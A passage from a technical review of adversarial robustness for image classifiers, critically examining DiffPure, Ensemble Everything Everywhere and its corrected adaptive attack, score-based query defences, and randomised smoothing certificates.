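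On ImageNet at 4/255, adversarial training and DiffPure appeared about equally robust, at 39.11% and 38.71%. But Lee and Kim ran only 20 attack steps against the purifiers in this test, instead of 200, and memory limited the surrogate to ten network runs. The only evidence that DiffPure matches adversarial training for the norm used in training therefore comes from the weaker test. Only certification methods that use diffusion models as denoisers provide firmer guarantees for these models.

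Diffusion models generated about 50 million extra training images for the best adversarially trained network in that table, and these images account for part of its accuracy. But using a diffusion model to clean the inputs of such a network can lower its accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues had reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness further. When Lee and Kim tested this combination with a stronger attack, accuracy fell from 69.03% for the network alone to 58.24% with 100 steps of added noise and 52.97% with 200.

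## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a defence overclaimed and an attack that had to be corrected

DiffPure randomised the input without changing the classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, randomised the input and also built an ensemble from the layers of a single network. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Three months later, attackers reported reducing the robust accuracy of a released version of the model to 4%, but they had mistakenly exceeded the perturbation budget, and their corrected figure is 11.3%.

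### Four resolutions and a prediction from every layer

The defence makes four copies of each 32 by 32 pixel photograph, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges the smaller ones to full size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. It stacks the copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 of the colour range in one place and 0.2 in another, both several times the attacker's limit of 0.031. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, which constantly make tiny movements and so never rely on one still frame.

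Ensemble Everything Everywhere took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the stacked images. It also added a linear probe to each of the network's 54 layers, which is a one-layer classifier that predicts the label from that layer's activations. Attacks on the network's final output had little effect on most of these probes. If the network mistook an altered image of a dog for a car, the probes on the early and middle layers still mostly predicted a dog. Similarly, attacks on a single early, middle or late layer mainly fooled other layers in the same group.

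Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that an attacker would have to fool many layers at once, which would be hard. But as with the transfer tests on DVERGE, results from attacking one layer are weak evidence about an attack on all of them.

### CrossMax on three layers

Averaging the layers' scores would let one very confident layer decide the result. CrossMax, the replacement, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Let $Z_{ic}$ be the score that layer $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax computes

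$$A_{ic}=Z_{ic}-\max_{k}Z_{ik},\qquad B_{ic}=A_{ic}-\max_{j}A_{jc},$$

and then takes the second-highest value of $B_{ic}$ across the layers as the final score $Y_c$ for class $c$. The first subtraction sets every layer's favourite class to 0, so a layer gains nothing from having large scores overall. The second sets the best layer for every class to 0. Some versions take the third-highest value, or the median when the members are separate networks. In an outside re-implementation, *self ensembling resnet152*, the choice between second and third made a difference of only 1% to 2%.

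Here is the calculation for three layers and three classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, raw scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, raw scores | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 3, raw scores | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 2.33 | **4** | 0.33 |
| Layer 1, after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Layer 2, after both subtractions | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 3, after both subtractions | −9 | 0 | −5 |
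| **CrossMax (second-highest)** | **0** | −1 | −1 |

The mean picks class 2 because layer 3 is so confident. CrossMax picks class 1, which the other two layers prefer.

An attacker who wants the model to predict class 2 needs to close the gap between $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Two layers rank class 1 first, so the first subtraction sets their class 1 entries to exactly 0, and small changes to the scores leave $Y_1$ at 0. $Y_2$ comes from layer 2 alone and equals $Z_{22}-Z_{21}=2-3=-1$. So only two of the nine raw scores affect the gap, compared with six if the mean is used.

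Suppose the attack raises layer 1's score for class 2 from 1 to 3. That is two thirds of the increase needed to make class 2 layer 1's top class, but no CrossMax output changes, so the gradient doesn't steer PGD towards this change.

In general, each output depends on at most four raw scores at a time. With 54 layers and ten classes, at most 40 of the 540 scores carry any gradient, and this set can change abruptly as the attack alters the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this switching a strength because the attacker has to keep adapting to it. It does make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples, but it would do so even if they were plentiful.

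### The reported robustness

They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255:

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Layers also combined with CrossMax | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
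| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |
| Best adversarially trained network at the time | – | 73.71% | – | 42.67% |

The defence understandably attracted attention. The three-network version had 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it beat the best adversarially trained network by more than 5 points. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), a post announcing the paper, Fort said the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than rival methods. Perturbations made against the model also tended to look like the attacker's target class rather than noise.

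The CIFAR-10 figures for these models come from 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the 4-point lead over the record that they gained with adversarial training could easily be chance. The CIFAR-100 results are more precise, since most used 512 images.

In the full results, every model's overall accuracy under attack is higher than the accuracy listed for either of AutoAttack's two component attacks. For example, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch has 64.06% overall but 51.56% and 44.53% for the components. This could not happen with a deterministic model, because an image counts as robust only if it survives both attacks. As with the random transformations, AutoAttack probably stopped on many images after a chance misclassification, and the model then classified them correctly on new random draws.

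Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, they kept the two subtractions but then took a mean instead of the second-highest value, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that masking would have caused a more drastic fall. But averaging gives the attacker more gradient to use, so a fall of 19 points is also consistent with masking. Both versions kept the random inputs, which could have hidden further weaknesses in either.

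In another experiment, they combined ten ResNet-18s and attacked them at 4/255. Accuracy was 4% with the median alone, 4% with the first subtraction added, and 22% with both subtractions. Nearly all of the measured gain depended on the second subtraction, but that step is not what stops one overconfident member from deciding the result. In the worked example, the second-highest raw scores are 3, 2 and 0, so class 1 wins without any subtraction. Part of the gain may have come from making the model harder to attack with gradients.

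### The attack by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). The figures below are from their corrected 2025 version.

A plot of the loss around the original image showed a surface full of spikes. PGD works best when this surface is fairly smooth, because the slope at one point then predicts the loss a short distance away. The spikes remained when the randomness was switched off, so averaging over random draws could not have solved the problem alone. The attack also passed only 60% of the cases in a unit test, which plants adversarial examples in a modified model and checks whether the attack finds them. Because it missed so many examples known to exist, its failure to find any in another model would not show that there were none.

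They then strengthened the attack in stages, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Longer PGD | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% |
| Expectation over transformation (EOT) added | 27.5% |
| Further adjustments | 11.3% |

Replacing CrossMax made the biggest difference. The attackers built a copy of the model that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, computed the perturbation on the copy, and tested it on the real defence. Using a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes usually weakens an attack, but it worked here, probably because the two models share all their weights and differ only in the last step, which combines the scores.

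An input that fools the copy may still not fool the real defence. In the worked example, averaging already gives the wrong class while CrossMax gives the right one, so an attack that stopped as soon as it fooled the copy would fail. It has to continue until more layers change their predictions.

EOT removed only another 5 points, although the defence adds far more noise than the attacker is allowed to. An evaluator who had dealt only with the randomness would therefore have missed the larger obstacle. We can't conclude that randomness contributed little, because each row builds on the ones above it and EOT's effect might have been larger or smaller at another stage.

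On CIFAR-100, the complete attack lowered accuracy from 48% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues used 100 images per dataset, so both final figures have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The figures are too imprecise for comparing two similar defences, but the falls of 50 and 34 points are far too large to be due to chance.

### A budget that grew with every round

The first version, from November 2024, had reported much lower figures of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce them with his own code and then found the reason in the attackers' code.

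The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Within a round, the code correctly limited the change to 8 levels, but it measured that change from the image at the start of the round instead of from the original photograph. If $\eta_k$ is the change made in round $k$, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$\delta_n=\eta_1+\eta_2+\dots+\eta_n,\qquad \|\eta_k\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

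so the only guarantee is $\|\delta_n\|_\infty\le n\epsilon$. A colour value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, about 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. With 20 rounds the limit is 160 levels, enough to turn every photograph into the same flat grey.

Not every image reached that limit, but one that Fort reproduces changed by 83 levels, which is plainly visible. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

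Each round respected its own limit, so no check inside a single round would have caught the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate script that compares the finished adversarial images with the original photographs. The script doesn't depend on how the attack works or how many stages it has, so it can't repeat the attack's bookkeeping errors.

The correction raised accuracy from 4% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 14% on CIFAR-100, so the first version overstated how completely the defence fails. The corrected attack still removes most of the claimed robustness. Similarly, the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning turned out to have used a faulty copy of the defence, but a later attack still removed most of the robustness claimed for it.

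### Perturbations that look like the target class

Zhang and colleagues say that how the perturbations looked was perhaps the most convincing part of the original case. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", under which a model is robust if attacks on it typically make sense to a human. In their examples, an attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from plain grey, gradient steps towards a class produced recognisable pictures of it.

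The hypothesis fails for this model, which has such gradients but only about 11% robust accuracy. One reason is that the pictures show where the gradient leads, while robust accuracy depends on every permitted perturbation. Another is that the attacks on the pear and the cloud could change each value by up to 128 levels, sixteen times the usual budget of 8, so they reveal little about what happens within that budget.

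The way the defence prepares its input also affects how the gradient looks. Let $D_r$ be the operation that shrinks the image to $r$ pixels a side and enlarges it again, and let $g_r$ be the gradient at that copy. By the chain rule, the gradient at the original image is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{r\in\{32,16,8,4\}}D_r^{\top}g_r .$$

At $r=4$, each value covers a patch about 8 pixels wide. Even if $g_4$ were pure noise, $D_4^{\top}g_4$ would be broad patches of light and dark, which look more like parts of a picture than speckle does. Averaging over random shifts smooths the gradient further.

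Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments support this explanation. They attacked seven undefended ImageNet classifiers, writing the perturbation as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 to 224 pixels. When they added random noise and shifts during the attack, the results looked like the target class to people. In a similar attack on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a perturbation at full resolution alone looked like noise, but it became recognisable as they added random noise, shifts and finally the other resolutions. The defence also builds noise, shifts and multiple resolutions into its input, so interpretable attacks are to be expected whether or not it works.

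### Fort's reply and the untested versions

Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". He points out that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration model from a public notebook. With a stronger model that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and an adaptive attack limited to 8/255, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The note gives few details of that attack, and accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Even if the figure is correct, it is far below both the 46.29% originally reported for a single network of this kind and the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained network.

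He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images altered within the 8/255 limit: a house that the model classified as a road, and the sea, which it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the model. If perturbations this small do change what people see, some of the measured failures are errors in the labels.

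That could well be true of some CIFAR-100 images, which are tiny and often ambiguous even before an attack. But two selected images can't show how common it is, and a short list of options makes people more likely to agree with the model. Fort doesn't report what the audience would have said about the unaltered photographs. A proper test would show people a random sample of attacked and clean images, without telling them which were which, and let them choose from all 100 classes.

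Zhang and colleagues could not attack the combination of three networks, which produced the 72%, or the adversarially trained versions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. No outside group appears to have published an adaptive test of these models since. The adversarially trained version may well keep more than 11% accuracy under attack, since adversarial training usually provides some robustness. However, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it only on one-step FGSM examples, computed through the same random inputs that made the model hard to attack. Its reported 78.13% also comes from AutoAttack, which overstated the robustness of the released CIFAR-10 model by about 50 points.

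## Random noise against attackers who can only send queries

Nearly all the attacks described so far use the model's weights. Someone attacking an online service usually doesn't have these and can only submit images and read the outputs. A score-based attacker sees a score or probability for every class, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Noise is more likely to work against these attackers than against white-box attackers, because they learn about the model only from outputs that the defender can disturb.

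### Searching with scores alone

Score-based attacks usually try to lower the margin

$$J(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the right label. The margin is positive while the model is right. Square Attack, published in 2020, lowers it by random search. It changes a random square patch of the picture, submits the result, and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. It repeats this until the margin is negative or the queries run out, and never needs a gradient.

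This works very well on undefended models. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran it on a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.05, somewhat larger than the usual 8/255. It succeeded on every image, after 115 queries on average.

Other score-based attacks estimate the gradient. They pick a random direction $u$ and a small step $\mu$, and compute

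$$\frac{J(x+\mu u)-J(x)}{\mu}\,u .$$

Both methods rely on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. A defender can hide this difference with noise that rarely changes the label. For example, noise that moves a score from 0.90 to 0.93 doesn't matter to an ordinary user, but it can hide the change of 0.01 that an attacker is looking for. Earlier defences added this noise to the input, to the features inside the network or to the raw output scores.

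### The cost of averaging

Suppose that two images have margins that differ by 0.01, and that every reading carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single readings then has a standard deviation of 0.071, and the attacker picks the better image only 56% of the time. With $n$ readings of each image, the standard deviation falls to

$$0.05\sqrt{2/n}.$$

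Averaging $n=200$ readings per candidate reduces the standard error to 0.005, half the true difference, and the attacker is then right about 98% of the time. An attack that tries 115 candidates would take about 23,000 queries instead of 115. The adversarial example still exists, and the defence has only increased the number of queries needed to find it. An attacker who accepts more wrong decisions can use far fewer readings.

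Noise can also stall a search if the attack stores the lowest margin it has seen, because it will eventually store one that was low by luck. Among 100 readings of equally good images, the lowest will typically be about 0.125 below the true margin, and an image that improves the margin by 0.01 will then almost never give a lower reading. The attack can avoid this by querying the current image again at each comparison, which takes one extra query each time.

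Repeated queries also reveal that a defence is random. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded any that got inconsistent answers, which raised its attack rate by 16.7%.

### Random scaling of the scores

Random Logit Scaling, a defence by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the raw scores by one random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so clean accuracy stays the same. If an image has raw scores of 6, 4 and 1, for example, the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.44 for $m=0.5$, 0.76 for $m=1$ and nearly 1 for $m=5$.

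The team compared this with the three older kinds of noise, using Square Attack with each query repeated and the answers averaged. The table gives the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | 1 query per image | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (0.01) | 0.78 points | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 points | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
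| Score noise | 0.44 points | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

Random scaling does better than the older defences in every column, but averaging still doubles the attack's success against the wider range. The older defences seem to recover when each query is repeated 100 times, probably because the attacker's budget of 10,000 queries was then enough to test only 100 candidates.

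Dashtbani and colleagues admit that an attacker who repeats queries often enough may be able to average out the randomness. They still claim "genuine robustness" because, without averaging, the attack's success rate hardly rises with the query budget. For the wider range, it was 44.5% at both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% at 10,000.

Their own paper contains a counterexample, an older defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) that uses no randomness. It alters the scores so that the margin appears to rise and fall in waves as the true margin shrinks. Attack success rates against AAA were almost the same as those against random scaling, at 44.0% after 1,000 queries, 44.5% after 5,000 and 46.2% after 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues then wrote an attack that reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for ten steps, and success rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, at an average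 of 2,946 queries. A success rate that barely rises with more queries may therefore only mean that the attack's search is stuck.

Averaging is also a clumsy way to attack random scaling. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be the three largest raw scores. The ratio

$$\frac{mz_1-mz_2}{mz_1-mz_3}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

doesn't depend on $m$. In the example it is 0.4 on every query, and it reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie. An attacker could run Square Attack on this ratio and get noise-free comparisons from single queries. In the stated threat model the service returns the scaled raw scores, which is all the attacker needs. If it returned probabilities, the differences between their logarithms would give the same ratio, unless a large $m$ had rounded the small probabilities to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging, so the figures above are likely to be well below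 what an attack designed for this defence would achieve.

### Misleading scores without noise

A defence that always gives the same answer to the same query leaves nothing to average. AAA was an early attempt, and Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also broke it by reversing direction. Their replacement divides the margin into intervals of length $\tau=6$, in units of raw score. If the true margin is $r$ above the bottom of its interval, the defence returns one of two values, measured from the same point:

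$$\text{high}=h\tau+(1-h)\,r,\qquad \text{low}=h\tau-h\,r,\qquad h=0.3 .$$

The high value falls as the attack makes progress, and the low value rises. The attacker gets one or the other depending on where $r$ lies in a pattern of narrow stripes, each 0.12 wide.

Suppose the true margin is 5.1 and the attacker sees 5.37. A new candidate has a true margin of 4, in a "low" stripe, so the attacker sees 0.6 and accepts it. The next candidate is better, with a true margin of 3, but the attacker sees 3.9 and rejects it. Every margin between 0 and 4 would show up as more than 0.6, so the search is stuck unless it can jump from 4 to below zero in one step.

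Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images with Square Attack, a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried three changes to the attack: accepting worse candidates half the time, accepting them with a probability that falls over time (simulated annealing), and reversing direction when stuck. These are the accuracies for a WideResNet-50:

| Attack | No defence | Input noise (0.01) | AAA, wave version | Dashed Line Defense |
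|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accepting worse candidates | 36.4% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reversing direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The defence's lowest accuracy is 60.9%, under simulated annealing. But that attack is weak even against the undefended network, which keeps 58.1% accuracy. None of the attack variants repeats queries to average out input noise, so the 46.4% accuracy for the input-noise defence is probably too high as well.

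Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the high and low values at random, but rightly rejected the idea because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared, then minimise the larger one. They gave the expected number of queries as five when the two values are equally likely, but it is three, one for the first value and an average of two more for the other.

The attacker doesn't need to repeat anything, though. High values always lie between 1.8 and 6 above the bottom of the interval, and low values between 0 and 1.8, so the attacker can tell which kind a value is from a single answer. A value of 0.6 must be a low one, so the true margin is $(1.8-0.6)/0.3=4$. A value of 3.9 must be a high one, so the true margin is $(3.9-1.8)/0.7=3$. Anyone who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can undo the defence exactly without knowing where the stripes are, whether or not the defence is random.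 By Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender should assume the attacker knows both numbers. The paper's attacks don't include this one, and its claim that the attacker can't tell high values from low ones is wrong for an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$.

Gradient confusion, a third defence, can't be undone with two lines of algebra. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object to random defences because attackers can average over them, and use a fixed bias instead. For each query, the defence looks for new probabilities whose margin $\tilde J$ has a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one:

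$$\min\ \big\langle\nabla_x J(x),\,\nabla_x\tilde J(x)\big\rangle\quad\text{with}\quad\|p-\tilde p\|_1\le 0.5 .$$

Here $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the true and returned probabilities. The top label stays the same. Solving the problem approximately adds about 15% to the running time. This defence distorts the scores more than the others do. On ImageNet the average total change was 0.58, which is over the nominal limit, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

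With 1,000 queries, plain Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, against 47.3% for random scaling and 43.4% for AAA. Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on ImageNet with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Defence | Averaging over 10 queries | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

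They take the larger figure in each row as the worst case and conclude that their defence is the most robust. However, plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion on the same network, so both "adaptive" attacks were weaker than the ordinary one. Averaging is expected to do worse, because the defence gives the same answer to all ten repeats of a query and nine of them are wasted. With 33.8% as the worst case, the defence's lead over random scaling shrinks to about 2 points.

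Javeri and colleagues' theory also suggests that the bias slows a search without stopping it. For small random steps, the chance that the false and true margins change in opposite directions is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. Many angles in their ImageNet samples were near 50 degrees, which gives a 28% chance. On CIFAR-10 the average angle along an attack was only 25 to 28 degrees. The search should still reduce the true margin until it reaches a point where the false one can't go any lower. Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, so most of them succeeded almost at once, and the other attacks probably got stuck. Restarting from different random changes is an obvious thing to try.

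Each of these results comes from a group that designed one of the defences. The gradient confusion paper isn't an independent check on random scaling, because Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both papers. The best-supported finding is that AAA fails, since two separate groups broke it with much the same attack.

### Trying again until it works

So far the attacker has used repeated queries to learn about the model. Against a defence that can change its label from one query to the next, repetition can also be the attack itself. If a fixed image fools the model on a share $q$ of random draws, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

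$$1-(1-q)^k .$$

For $q=0.1$ and 20 attempts, this is 88%. Seven attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how well a defence withstands repeated attempts. Suppose a deterministic defence fails on 10% of images, while an attacker can make a random defence fail 10% of the time on every image. Both score 90%, but an attacker who submits each image 20 times beats the deterministic defence on 10% of images and the random one on 88%. The even mixture of two classifiers, which looked like an improvement when the attacker had a single try, falls from 50% accuracy to 3% after five. Athalye and colleagues' test of random resizing, which counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten, is even less suited to this attacker, who needs only one success.

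The attacker may not need to perturb the image. If noise makes a model mislabel an unmodified photograph on 1% of queries, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one error.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly make a defence more vulnerable to a repetitive attacker, and that a defence can often keep its robustness without it. The paper advises designers to avoid randomness wherever possible, in both deployment and testing, and to evaluate a deterministic version of any random defence. Removing the randomness also allows testing with Subspace Gridsweep, the paper's own evaluation tool. The advice fits the DiffPure results, where a version that added no noise after the start was much easier to test and lost less than 5 points of robustness.

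Some evaluations rule out repeated attempts by definition. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) describe an attack as a game in which the attacker may query the classifier freely but gets credit for only one submission per original image, so that trivial variations of one adversarial example can't inflate the success rate. This rule makes sense for a deterministic model, but for a random one it excludes attackers who can try repeatedly and need only one success.

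A defender could derive the random draw from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel by one level, so this only stops exact copies. Random scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion don't have the resubmission problem, since none of them changes the label.

### When a larger query bill protects the model

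Forcing an attacker to send more queries can be worthwhile if the service limits queries or charges for them. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day per account, the 23,000 queries in the averaging example take 23 days. Ten accounts would reduce that to two or three days, so the limit has to be hard to get around. Charging for queries deters someone who wants to get one picture past a filter more than someone who expects to make a lot of money from the attack.

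Noise probably helps most by making attacks easier to detect. To average out the noise, an attacker must send many identical or nearly identical queries, which a service that keeps a query history can look for. Fu and colleagues note that such monitoring limits how many queries an attacker can make, and Dashtbani and colleagues expect the extra queries to make attacks easier to spot. Neither paper tests its defence together with a detector, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

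Sharad and colleagues found that white-box attacks beat all three random defences they tested, but needed more steps or larger perturbations as the noise grew. They suggest that random defences may be safe when an attacker must produce adversarial examples in real time or is limited to small distortions. The extra steps don't protect the model if the attacker can prepare the image in advance, and an adversarial example that took a week to find may keep working for as long as the model is in use.

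Attackers can also avoid the extra queries if they have more than query access. With a copy of the weights, they can compute gradients without sending any queries, and with a similar model, they can try examples that transfer. Defences that change the scores but preserve the label have a further limit, because an attacker can ignore the scores and use a decision-based attack. These attacks typically need thousands of queries where a score-based attack needs dozens. Since the labels are exactly those of the undefended model, such a defence cannot force an attacker to use more queries than a decision-based attack on the undefended model would need.

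## Randomised smoothing: a use of noise that comes with a proof

The query defences use noise to hinder the attacker, who can often average it out with enough queries. Randomised smoothing instead uses noise to turn a classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same within a known distance of the input. The new classifier already averages over the noise, so the attacker gains nothing by doing the same.

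### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from any classifier $f$, known as the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input $x$, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. With unlimited copies this gives the smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_\eta\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

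Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced the first version, PixelDP. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database, so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If $s_k(x)$ is the noisy score for class $k$, between 0 and 1, the right amount of noise ensures that

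$$\mathbb E[s_k(x)]\le e^{a}\,\mathbb E[s_k(x+\delta)]+b$$

for every $\delta$ within the budget, where $a$ and $b$ are small constants. The top label $k$ then can't change as long as its average score exceeds $e^{2a}$ times the runner-up's, plus $(1+e^a)b$. One factor of $e^a$ allows for a fall in the top score and the other for a rise in a rival's.

This bound is valid but loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one for Gaussian noise. Suppose $f$ gives noisy copies of $x$ the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\ell_2$ length below

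$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

### Why the bound covers every attack

The noisy copies of $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ follow the same distribution shifted by $\delta$. The attacker controls only this shift. A bounded shift can change the probability of any event only by a bounded amount, so it remains to find the event whose probability falls the most.

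That event turns out to be a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with the cloud moving towards the other side. Only the direction of $\delta$ matters then, and the problem reduces to a one-dimensional normal distribution. A half-space with probability $p_A$ extends $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations beyond the centre. The attack moves the centre $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations towards the boundary, which leaves the top class with a probability of at least

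$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

By the same argument, a rival class's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The top class stays ahead while its lower bound is larger than this upper bound, and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker finds $\delta$ or how $f$ works internally. The base classifier may be random, non-differentiable or easily fooled by PGD. Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius can't be increased without knowing more about $f$, since for any longer $\delta$ there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed prediction changes.

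### A worked case

Take $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, so that $p_B$ is at most 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56=0.64$. The worst case for perturbations of different lengths looks like this:

| $\ell_2$ length of $\delta$ | Lowest possible probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 1.74 | 1.4% |

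The last row is included because an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255=1.74$. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the budget in most of the other cases. It covers any change of up to about 2.9/255 per value, which is $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$. To certify a radius of 1.74 at this noise level, the base classifier would have to give the same label to 99.975% of the noisy copies.

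### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class comes up. They use the count to calculate a lower confidence limit that exceeds the true $p_A$ at most 0.1% of the time. To be safe, they assume all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the limit is one half or lower, the procedure abstains.

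This is sometimes too cautious, because with many classes the top one can be well ahead without having a majority. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can still certify such an image. For instance, at $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.45$ and $p_B=0.15$ give a radius of 0.23.

The certified radius depends heavily on the number of copies. If 90% of the copies get the top label at $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is a little under 0.4 with 100 copies and 0.63 with 100,000. Even when all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit is only $0.001^{1/n}$, which caps the radius at about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000.

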